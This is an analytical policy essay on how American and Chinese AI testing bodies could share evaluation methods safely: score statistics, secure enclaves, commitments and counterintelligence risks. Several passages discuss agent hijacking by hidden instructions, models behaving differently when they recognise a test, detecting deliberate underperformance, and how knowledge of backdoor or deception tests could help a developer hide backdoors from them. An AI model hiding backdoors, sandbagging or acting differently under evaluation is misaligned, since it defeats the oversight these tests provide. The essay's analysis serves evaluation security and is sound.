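The totals alone would not have shown whether the difference was due to luck. The scores could still have been 124 and 102 if A had solved 70 tasks that B failed and B had solved 48 that A failed. The test statistic would then have been 22² / 118, or about 4.1, which is barely distinguishable from luck.

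Chance produces many disagreements even when nothing has changed. In the third joint exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of 79 tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing them on others. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, two identical runs will disagree on it half the time. McNemar's test allows for this because chance adds disagreements in both directions. But it assumes that the tasks are independent. If 20 of A's 34 extra successes depended on one file missing from B's system, they would amount to a single piece of evidence.

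The teams can now trace the gap by giving B's set-up A's features one by one. They should start with the marking, because they can mark the existing records again without rerunning the model. These results are invented:

| Change to B's set-up | B's total | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 22 |
| Use A's marking program | 107 | 17 |
| Also allow three attempts per task, as A did, instead of one | 117 | 7 |
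| Also add A's tool for reading files | 122 | 2 |

Marking accounted for five tasks of the gap, attempts for ten and the tool for five. Luck could easily account for the remaining two tasks. The shares for attempts and the tool depend on the order of the changes, because some tasks can be solved with either one. If B had added the tool first, it might have gained eight tasks from the tool and seven from the attempts. The teams could run both orders if the exact shares matter.

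They should also read the 12 tasks that only B solved. A may have a fault of its own that its higher total hides, such as a marking program that rejects correct answers in an unusual format.

### Harmless substitute tasks

Teams can also practise a method on a harmless subject. To compare how they mark biology answers, for example, they could ask a model to explain why a yeast culture failed, then have experts on each side mark the same 100 answers. If the experts disagree on 20 of them, the marking guide is probably too vague. A guide to pathogen questions written the same way would probably have the same fault, and the teams would have found it without discussing a pathogen.

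When testing agents, testers can replace the tools instead of the subject. In the fraud and data-leak part of the third joint exercise, the institutes wrote tools that imitated actions such as searching a website without performing them, so an agent could attempt something harmful without affecting a real person.

The imitations were not always realistic enough. One search tool modelled on GitHub, a code-sharing site, did not accept search terms that work on the real site, so agents failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Some agents also read the attackers' hidden instructions as ordinary text, which made those attacks look weaker than realistic ones might be. Agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

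Singapore and South Korea built more realistic test environments for their bilateral exercise. Their agents handled 12 routine tasks, such as preparing files for a new employee, using local copies of email, database and programming services that also contained irrelevant material. The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the agents but built their test systems separately. American and Chinese teams could do the same, because this arrangement let both institutes study the same problem without either handing over its system.

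In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) reported that none of the three agents completed every job correctly and safely. They also described a scoring problem that would affect many other tests. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak a password in one, so the institutes marked that item "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. If an agent fails early and seven of its ten safety items do not apply, it can score 100% by passing the other three. The institutes therefore tracked both the score and the number of items that did not apply.

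They also worded each item as narrowly as they could. Markers can check "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (an API key is a kind of password for software) more consistently than they can check a rule against disclosing sensitive information. American and Chinese testers could compare their marking rules on tasks like these without discussing weapons or political content.

A substitute can reveal faults in a method but is much less useful for ruling them out. Questions about yeast should not trigger refusals, so two teams could get identical results on yeast and very different ones on pathogens because one was better at getting past refusals. Marking answers to the real questions may also require knowledge that few markers have. And if the substitute is so easy that both teams score 98%, it will hide differences that would appear on a harder test. After a successful trial, each team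 would still have to check the method privately on its own dangerous questions.

### Pass or fail instead of a score

After such a private check, a team that wants to share something about the result without giving the score could tell the other side only whether the model met an agreed threshold, such as solving at least 120 of 200 tasks. A single answer reveals little about the score, but answers for several different thresholds can reveal it exactly.

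A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, because zero counts too. Each yes-or-no answer can rule out about half of those that remain. Seven answers can distinguish at most 2⁷, or 128, scores and eight can distinguish 256, so eight are enough. Here is how a questioner could find a secret score of 124:

| Question | Answer | Possible scores left |
|---|---|---|
| At least 101? | Yes | 101–200 |
| At least 151? | No | 101–150 |
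| At least 126? | No | 101–125 |
| At least 113? | Yes | 113–125 |
| At least 119? | Yes | 119–125 |
| At least 122? | Yes | 122–125 |
| At least 124? | Yes | 124–125 |
| At least 125? | No | 124 |

The questioner succeeds by choosing each threshold after hearing the previous answer. Eight evenly spaced thresholds fixed beforehand would only have placed the score in one of nine bands, each about 22 points wide. The two sides should therefore agree on the thresholds, preferably just one or two, before either runs the test.

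The limit also has to cover later meetings and different people. Otherwise, eight officials can each ask one question and together learn as much as one official who asks eight. If officials repeat a question about successive models, the first "yes" shows them roughly when the other country's models reached the level they asked about.

A pass-or-fail result also hides how close the result was. A model with a true success rate of 62% would solve 124 of 200 tasks on average, but it would fall short of 120 on about one in four fresh sets of similar tasks. Two honest teams could therefore give opposite answers about the same model. They could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to report scores within a range, say 110 to 130, as "unclear".

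A team comparing methods could report only whether they agree. For example, CAISI could run its own marking method and a published Chinese one on an unreleased model, then say only that the two scores were within five points. The Chinese team would learn that its method still works on a stronger model without learning the score. This would still leak a little information, because methods agree most easily when a model solves almost everything or almost nothing. Several close agreements on tests known to be hard would suggest an extreme score.

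### Committing to a test in advance

All these answers require the other side to trust the team's account of what it ran. A cryptographic commitment removes one source of doubt by showing that the team did not change its test after seeing the results.

The team puts its questions and marking rules into a file and adds a long random number. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It then sends the string to the other side. With a sound hash function, nobody can recover the questions from the string or find a different file that produces the same string. When the team retires the test, it hands over the file and the random number. The other side recomputes the string and checks that it matches the one it received.

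Without the random number, a Chinese team that suspected CAISI of using a particular public benchmark could compute the string for that benchmark and see whether it matched.

A team can also make a separate commitment to each task and reveal only a sample. Suppose 20 of 200 tasks are faulty and the other side picks ten at random to inspect. The other side has about a two in three chance of finding at least one faulty task, and the remaining 190 tasks stay secret. The team should treat the ten inspected tasks as used up, because they are no longer secret.

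Commitments are more useful with open-weight models because the model will still be available when the test becomes public, so the other side can rerun the whole evaluation. Both teams should also compare hashes of the model file at the start. According to the 2024 pilot, differences in model version and compression can change a score, and a matching hash rules out both.

A commitment doesn't show whether the test is good or whether the team ran it properly. A team could also commit to ten different tests, run them all and later open only the one with the most convenient result. To prevent this, the two sides could exchange exactly one commitment each on an agreed date and promise to open it whatever the result.

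### Running a private test on a private model

The hardest case arises when one side has a secret test and the other a secret model. Normally somebody has to give way. If the testers send their questions to the developer's online service, the developer can read them, and if the developer hands over the model, it risks losing it. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, offers a way for both to keep their secrets:

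1. One party rents a computer with suitable chips and starts the agreed software. It can switch the computer off but has no other special control.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the testers upload their questions. The chip encrypts its memory so that the company running the data centre cannot read it.
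4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of it, but the hidden parts can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Both approve the run. The computer releases the result to whichever party they have chosen, then shuts down.

In 2024 OpenMined, an American non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried it with staff from Anthropic and Britain's institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and most of the rest was spent agreeing what to run.

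The first pilots with real confidential data followed in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, covering subjects including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute tested the same model on its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

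The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives no scores for Gemini. The pilots are evidence that two organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system, but they don't show whether it would survive a determined attack.

The report describes the remaining gaps. Google's code for running the model included private components that the testers could not fully inspect, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the operating system to check it. Google's services signed and verified the evidence of what the computer was running, so the testers had to trust the company whose model they were testing. That may be acceptable between Google and a friendly evaluator, but a Chinese ministry would probably reject it, as would CAISI if Alibaba were in Google's place.

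AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and marked them. This revealed little about a public model like Gemini, but a rival could learn a lot from an unreleased model's answers and might train its own model on them. An American–Chinese version would need to mark the answers inside the enclave and release only a pass or fail. Because both sides must approve every run, either could refuse extra questions that would expose the score.

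Tests of hacking ability would be harder to run this way. The pilots used written questions and answers, whereas a hacking agent writes and runs its own commands, which nobody can review beforehand. The practice machines it attacks would also have to be inside the enclave, and the software would have to keep the agent from sending anything out. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that the approach would be particularly important for cybersecurity tests, but the pilots have not yet shown that it works with an agent.

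Model size is another limit. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips before allowing for working memory. Enclaves spread over many chips may leak information through the timing of messages between them, a problem the 2024 team had listed for further research.

The choice of hardware would also be political. An enclave protects its users only if the chip's maker and the data centre's owner do not collude against them. The pilots used American chips in an American company's cloud, so Chinese participants would have good reason to worry about both. Moving the computer to a third country would address the worry about the data centre but not the chips. Washington's November restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power might also apply, so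 lawyers would have to check before anyone uploaded a model.

The signatures that prove what software is running may also be a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms affected by the flaws they announced in December, so designers should find out which signature method a chip uses and whether they can replace it.

New hardware might remove some of these problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would prove which model a test ran on and reveal only the final result to each side. CAISI is gaining experience with the existing technology through a research agreement it signed with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the agreement covers testing when models or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national-security reasons.

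An enclave would be more useful to Chinese testers than to CAISI, because CAISI can already download most leading Chinese models. But the American developers would have to agree to take part.

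## Counterintelligence objections and the answers to them

Even if two delegations kept to safe subjects, counterintelligence officers could still worry about who is going, what the participants know and whom they might meet socially. American officials and legislators have mostly raised such worries about other kinds of contact, including access to commercial models, visiting scientists and university grants. Planners therefore have to work out how far each objection applies to people who test AI.

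### The distillation advisory

The most serious recent accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

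According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid the buyers' identities and got around American developers' regional restrictions. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. American testers want to question engineers from Moonshot and Z.AI, so they could host employees of companies that their own security agencies accuse.

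China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry called the claims smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry mostly disputed how to describe the conduct, not whether it happened. Xinhua's account includes no response to the claim about resellers and hidden identities.

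The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. A Chinese delegation could reasonably raise this mistake, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek. The agencies accused the Chinese government only of probably knowing about the campaigns, a lesser charge than directing them.

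The advisory is weaker evidence against an exchange than it first appears. The companies needed paid accounts, not meetings with American testers, so cancelling a discussion of error margins would not close any of those accounts.

The agencies advised American developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and reported that the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. Methods for detecting whether a model is deliberately underperforming, or whether two online services are running the same model, could give these companies a test for altered answers. CAISI should therefore leave both subjects off the agenda, although they look like ordinary safety research.

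### What testers know

CAISI's testers see models from competing American developers, sometimes before release. A Chinese intelligence service that recruited an OpenAI employee would learn mainly about OpenAI, but a well-placed tester could tell it about several companies. Developers would have good reason to raise this objection, and because they give CAISI access voluntarily, one suspected leak might persuade them to stop.

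CAISI can still hold a meeting and deal with most of this objection by choosing the right people to send. NIST employs statisticians who can discuss error margins without ever having seen an unreleased model. It is also already a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without authority. Having tested Chinese models is not enough to make someone safe to send, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models that it ran without their outside protections. CAISI should still tell the developers beforehand who is going and what will be discussed.

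Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together, is harder to protect. An experienced tester can tell whether a stuck agent needs more time or has broken tools. Nobody has written this down, so a reviewer can't delete it from the slides. A good questioner can draw it out by suggesting a wrong explanation and waiting for the expert to correct it.

Spies have used conversations between scientists to obtain secrets. In 1985 the physicist Peter Lee, who had worked at American nuclear weapons laboratories, went to China to lecture, and friendly colleagues asked for his help. He met Chinese scientists in a Beijing hotel room and answered their questions about classified laser research. In 1997 he pleaded guilty over what he had told them.

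The usual reply is that people learn skills slowly. An apprentice may need months beside an expert, and a two-day meeting gives a visitor little practice. That is true of judgement built up over many tests, but an unpublished trick for keeping an agent on task can take a minute to explain. Prepared talks and written answers are therefore acceptable, but debugging an agent side by side is too risky for an early meeting, even though the testers would probably learn more from it.

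Questions can give information away as well. Suppose the Chinese delegation thinks there is a 50% chance that CAISI cannot run a hacking agent reliably for a full day. A team with that problem might ask about it 60% of the time, and a team without it 20% of the time. If an American asks, the Chinese estimate should rise to:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

If the question comes from a list that both sides must use, CAISI would ask it whether or not it had the problem, so the estimated chance that it does stays at 50%. The answers can still reveal information, so reviewers have to clear them too. American testers lose less from revealing a gap in their methods than from revealing one in a secret model, and CAISI already publishes many of its methods' limitations. The objection supports agreeing on the questions beforehand but only weakly supports asking none.

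### Tests as instructions for hiding or building

The hardest objection to answer is that sharing test methods could help developers hide the kind of behaviour the tests are meant to find. The House Homeland Security Committee has already warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in Chinese models' behaviour. If CAISI explained how it looks for backdoors, a developer or intelligence service that wanted to plant one could check whether CAISI's method would detect it before releasing the model. Sharing a test for deception carries a similar risk, because a developer could train a model to pass the test without making it honest.

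Tests of dangerous abilities also let a rival measure its own progress. Bucknall and colleagues noted that a difficult benchmark can become a target for developers, which could be useful if the benchmark measures safety.

CAISI can share a test more safely if a developer's easiest way to pass it is to make the model safer. Tests for agent hijacking meet this condition fairly well, provided that each side keeps some attacks secret. A Chinese developer that trains its agents to resist many kinds of hidden instructions also protects American users. If it trains only on the published attacks, its agents will probably fail the tests that use the secret ones.

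Backdoor searches fail this rule because anyone who knows how a search works can more easily hide a backdoor from it. Tests of hacking ability also fail it, because a model scores higher on them by getting better at hacking. CAISI could discuss how it counts successes on an old public hacking test, but it should fully accept the objection for its methods of finding backdoors and concealed abilities.

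### Visits and the limits on foreign researchers

An intelligence officer can use a visit to learn testers' names and faces and to create a pretext for contacting them later. A tester who met a Chinese colleague on a visit may later open a malicious attachment that appears to come from that colleague. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in its review of NIST's research security that countries of concern have tried to obtain information through joint research.

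NIST has been arguing with its scientists about such risks. In February 2026, managers told researchers that the institute would limit non-citizens to three years there, including time already served, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Reviews were to begin in late March with people from six "high-risk" countries, including China. Several hundred non-citizens worked at NIST's two campuses. Scientists there had seen nothing in writing about the restrictions.

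NIST then appeared to retreat. On 6 March, its acting director told staff in an email that NIST had no explicit ban on any nationality and no time limit, but was still reviewing its security rules (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). Managers stopped shortening contracts but did not restore the ones they had already shortened.

A separate set of criteria, which NIST updated in 2025, poses more of a problem for an exchange. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, it treats research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in China and six other countries as "high risk indicators". CnAISDA is based at Tsinghua University, so its representatives would probably meet that description through their affiliation alone.

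These rules mainly concern people who work inside NIST for months or years and have a desk, a badge and perhaps a network account. A guest at a two-day hotel meeting has none of these. The rules are a good reason not to meet on a NIST campus, but they have little bearing on meetings elsewhere.

University scientists face another restriction. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*; NSF, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*). By December the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for grant rules, but research groups were still asking it to revise its security policies (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups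 Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*). An American professor with an NSF grant should check the Chinese participants' employers before joining CAISI's delegation.

Recruitment and hacking are real risks, but both countries' intelligence services can already find many testers' names on published papers. A meeting adds personal contact, so the American participants should know how to report a recruitment approach and should treat messages they receive after the meeting with suspicion. They should also leave their work laptops at home.

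### The 2017 intelligence law and military ties

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for help. An American security officer could therefore argue that no Chinese tester, however honest, can promise to keep a secret from the Chinese state. Lawyers disagree about how broad the duty is, but a participant in Beijing would find it hard to refuse.

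The argument is convincing, but it matters less for an official exchange than for a private one. CnAISDA exists to represent China, and its members would report to their ministries even if no intelligence law required it. American testers would report to Washington too. The sensible response is to assume that the Chinese government will hear everything said in the exchange, and to say only what the US government is willing to tell it.

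Military ties create a more practical problem. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.AI, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA. It accused both of supporting China's military modernisation. CAISI belongs to the same department, so if either were invited, one Commerce office would be meeting an organisation that another has restricted. Planners should search the current list for each participant's full legal name.

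The export rules also cover conversation. If an American tells a Chinese national about controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to China (a "deemed export"), even if both people are in the United States. The rules control some technology for building hacking tools, and separate rules bar sharing technical data about military items with Chinese nationals in almost every case. Published information is generally exempt from both sets of rules.

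At an exchange, a tester can explain the formula for a standard error, which is in any statistics textbook, and can probably walk through a public benchmark's code. If someone asks her how an unpublished agent chains several software flaws together, she should not answer until a lawyer has checked whether sharing that information requires a licence.

In August 2026, Republican and Democratic legislators asked the Trump administration for a wider ban, which would bar Americans and American businesses from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). Such a ban need not affect a meeting with academics, but it could affect one that included a testing centre run by China's security ministry, because advice on better tests might count as support.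 The American side should ask who controls each Chinese institution and exclude any that answer to an intelligence service.

### What Washington could learn

Former American officials have argued that refusing to talk is a security risk. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue on AI as "self-preservation". She said that talking lets Washington see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and what has failed, as Chow reported.

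Chu was speaking from experience, but she gave no example of anything that AI talks had revealed. Her argument is also weaker for a subject on which China publishes so much. CAISI can already download Kimi K3 and measure its hacking ability, but the model file doesn't show why a Chinese laboratory chose a particular test or whether a developer's managers read the results. Contact would be most useful for learning about the people and institutions behind the tests.

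Beijing can also collect information at the same meeting. Because its best models are ahead of China's, the United States has more to lose from discussing unreleased models than from discussing how to test a Chinese open-weight model. Chu's argument therefore supports talks on a narrow range of subjects much better than talks on everything.

Several groups in Congress asked for contact in September:

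- Twenty-nine House Democrats asked the administration to seek shared standards and red lines, an emergency channel, and dialogue between American and Chinese researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).
- Seventeen senators wanted a formal agreement on guardrails and standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.
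- A bipartisan House group, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), urged stronger coordination with China on AI safety, "including testing and incident reporting".

The caucus's letter comes closest to supporting an exchange between testers, but its announcement does not mention CAISI. The caucus also called for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure, so its members evidently saw no contradiction between talks and deterrence. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw argued that the dialogue should continue in the next Congress. He said China's Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

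These letters show that CAISI would have some allies if legislators attacked it for meeting Chinese testers. They don't answer the security objections, since a senator can favour a testing agreement and still object to the particular engineer CAISI sends to discuss it.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

When the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, it helped a rival that had weapons aimed at American cities. But the United States also stood to benefit, because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to show that the leader in a technology may share something on its own initiative if it benefits from the rival having it.

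Like the early locks, much of the safest material in an AI exchange can be explained without revealing secrets. An American tester can explain how to keep a hacking agent inside an isolated network without saying how well any American agent hacks. Advice that stops an agent from escaping in Shanghai might prevent an attack on computers in Ohio. Neither side would have to visit the other's facilities, whereas in 1988 American and Soviet scientists had to go to each other's nuclear test sites to measure explosions.

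The comparison with nuclear weapon locks fails for elicitation. A lock makes a bomb harder to use without permission and adds nothing to its explosive power, whereas a better way of running an agent can make the agent more dangerous. The precedent also shows that Washington once judged such sharing worthwhile, but not how many Soviet weapons became safer or whether the advice prevented an accident.

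### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

The precedent with China is less reassuring. American nuclear weapons laboratories hosted Chinese scientists from the 1970s and began a formal programme with Chinese weapons laboratories in the mid-1990s. The two sides worked on arms-control verification and on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated some of the equipment at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing.

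In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads. The Cox Report also described scientific visits as an opportunity for Chinese intelligence collectors. The exchanges stopped, along with work on guarding nuclear material that had benefited both countries.

American intelligence agencies agreed that espionage had given China classified information and had probably sped up its weapons work. But in their April 1999 assessment, they could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from published material, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. The document at the centre of the case was dated 1988, several years before the formal programme began, so the programme could not have been the source of its contents.

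The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts and never charged him with passing secrets to China. The judge apologised to him for the conditions of his detention.

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) disputes the belief that China's nuclear programme succeeded mainly through "grand theft". China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before these exchanges began. Hecker was director of Los Alamos when the formal programme started, so he knew the work well but also had a stake in defending it. The test dates are strong evidence that China could build nuclear weapons without American visitors, but they don't show whether it later stole the designs of smaller, more advanced warheads.

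His account of the early contacts also gives the critics some support. At a Washington reception in 1979, the Los Alamos director Harold Agnew talked with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang and mentioned that his own interest was "defense science". Agnew didn't know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. A security officer planning a meeting of AI testers should check the participants' biographies.

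Information also went from China to the United States. After Agnew gave a talk at a Shanghai university in 1980, his hosts invited him back. He accepted on condition that he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site, and became its first Western visitor. He had left Los Alamos by then and went as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels, asked for pieces of drilled rock and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse. The rock could help American scientists judge how strongly the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, which they needed to know to estimate the size of Chinese tests from a distance.

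Like CAISI, the laboratories did open research alongside secret work and sometimes employed people who knew about both. Los Alamos kept its Chinese guests out of classified areas, but the scientists who met them could still know secrets from their classified work. AI secrets lose their value faster than nuclear ones. A warhead design may be useful for decades, while an elicitation technique can become common knowledge within a year. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, whereas no government has ever published a working warhead design.

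The exchanges provide some evidence for the tacit-knowledge objection and much stronger evidence of a political danger, which is that a spying scandal can end an exchange even when nobody has shown that the exchange caused the leak. CAISI should therefore keep a full record of who attended, what they showed and which questions they answered. If someone later accuses China of stealing a testing method, investigators could at least check whether the method came up at the meeting.

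### Beijing's fears

A Chinese security officer might remember Agnew's rocks and worry that an American tester could learn which abilities a Chinese laboratory cannot measure. CAISI might then look for those abilities in the next model it evaluates. A Chinese official opposing the meeting could also quote Chu's remark that contact helps Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them.

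In July 2026, Chinese companies refused to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress, which observers saw as a sign of Beijing's growing caution (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The group arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, but it also said China was willing to hold professional discussions. New American sanctions could therefore prevent an exchange from starting.

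On 16 October 2026 China also proposed tightening its own export rules, with controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

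Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A Shanghai tester who wanted to explain an unpublished agent might therefore need to ask a lawyer first, as an American would. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. Chinese participants could face serious penalties if they said too much, so the Americans should not mistake silence for bad faith.

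Both countries' export rules generally exempt published material. If the first meeting used only published tests and open-weight models, neither side would need many export licences. Each delegation would still need its own government's permission to attend.

### What safeguards can and cannot prevent

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared scripts | Planned remarks that reveal a secret | Unplanned answers, and guesses based on a refusal |
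| Staff without access to developers' secrets | Leaks about unreleased models | Leaks of general skill, or of what colleagues have told them |
| Neutral site | Access to either side's buildings and networks | Surveillance in the host country, and contact afterwards |
| Clean laptops and phones | Theft of stored work | Later phishing, and theft of anything typed during the trip |
| Debriefings | An approach or a pattern of questions going unnoticed | Disclosures that have already happened, or that a participant conceals |
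| Shared written record | Later disputes about what was said in the room | Leaks in private conversation |

A cleared script works best for a presentation, because reviewers can remove a sensitive number from a slide but can't foresee every question. Participants therefore need a standard reply, such as "we will answer in writing", and should use it for harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. If the Americans used it only when someone mentioned biological weapons, the Chinese delegation would learn which subject to investigate.

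Sending staff who know fewer secrets can make the exchange less useful. The safest delegate may be a statistician who has never run a hacking agent, and she would be little help to a Chinese engineer who wants to know why two scores differ. CAISI could pair her with a tester who has worked only on public models, while a colleague with wider access stays at home and answers written questions after a review. That would be slower, but it would keep the staff who know the most secrets away from the meetings.

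If the two sides met in a neutral country such as Singapore, neither would have to let the other into its offices. But the host's intelligence service might also try to listen in, and American export rules would still apply. Delegates should assume that someone is listening in the hotel and hold their private discussions in their own country.

Debriefings are useful because they can reveal that an odd question, which would mean little if only one delegate heard it, was put to four of them, which suggests that somebody assigned it. Officers should interview the delegates separately and soon after the meeting, before the delegates compare memories. But these interviews turn testers into sources of intelligence, and the Chinese side will assume that the interviews are happening. It would be better for both governments to acknowledge at the start that their delegates will report back, so that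 nobody has to pretend otherwise or promise secrecy they can't keep.

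## What official exchange adds to published research

In November 2026 Bessent gave the clearest official support so far for comparing test methods. He said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No public report shows that the exchange has taken place.

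"Best practices" are also what testers are most likely to publish. If Chinese and American testers can already read each other's methods, both governments could skip the meeting and avoid its security risks.

### The case against meeting

A Chinese team can already download:

- Britain's Inspect software, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used.
- CAISI's draft guidance on running benchmarks, which it released for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and its report on the statistics of AI tests, described in NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.
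- System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, gives scores at three levels of reasoning effort, some of them both with and without tools.
- The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science. The United States and China were among the 30 countries that took part in its interim edition in 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

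An American team can read the Shanghai laboratory's risk reports, the ForesightSafety benchmark from Beijing and China's national standard for content tests.

Official talks have a weak record by comparison. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 took months to prepare and produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the Chinese delegation's leaders came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not from the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance.

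At CnAISDA's closed workshop in July 2026, Andrew Yao, a Chinese supporter of cooperation, called for open methodologies and reproducible evaluations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. Testers can provide both by publishing, so a sceptic could conclude that a meeting would add only risk and some diplomatic credit for the two governments.

Sceptics are mostly right that official exchange adds little to published research on general methods. But published reports often leave out details that someone else would need to repeat the test.

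### Tests that outsiders could not repeat

OpenAI reported that its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b solved 60.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. It did not disclose the model's tools or the program that connected the model to them. On the test's public leaderboard, which used a different program, the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 26%, compared with the 62.4% OpenAI had published.

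Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, worked out what was missing. The leaderboard's logs showed that the larger model had called an editing tool it didn't have 860 times. Mavrin ran gpt-oss-20b without any tools, recorded which ones it called anyway, and built them, along with a program that used the model's own message format. The smaller model then scored 60.4%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. At a lower reasoning setting it scored 53.3%, against a published 53.2%.

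The two set-ups may have differed despite the match. At the higher setting, Mavrin restarted attempts that had run out of room for text, and OpenAI may not have.

This case gives some support to official exchange, because the published report was not enough to repeat the test and the solution came about eight months after the model's release. But it is better evidence for fuller publication than for meetings, since Mavrin solved the problem without meeting anyone at OpenAI, and OpenAI could have prevented it by publishing a list of tools.

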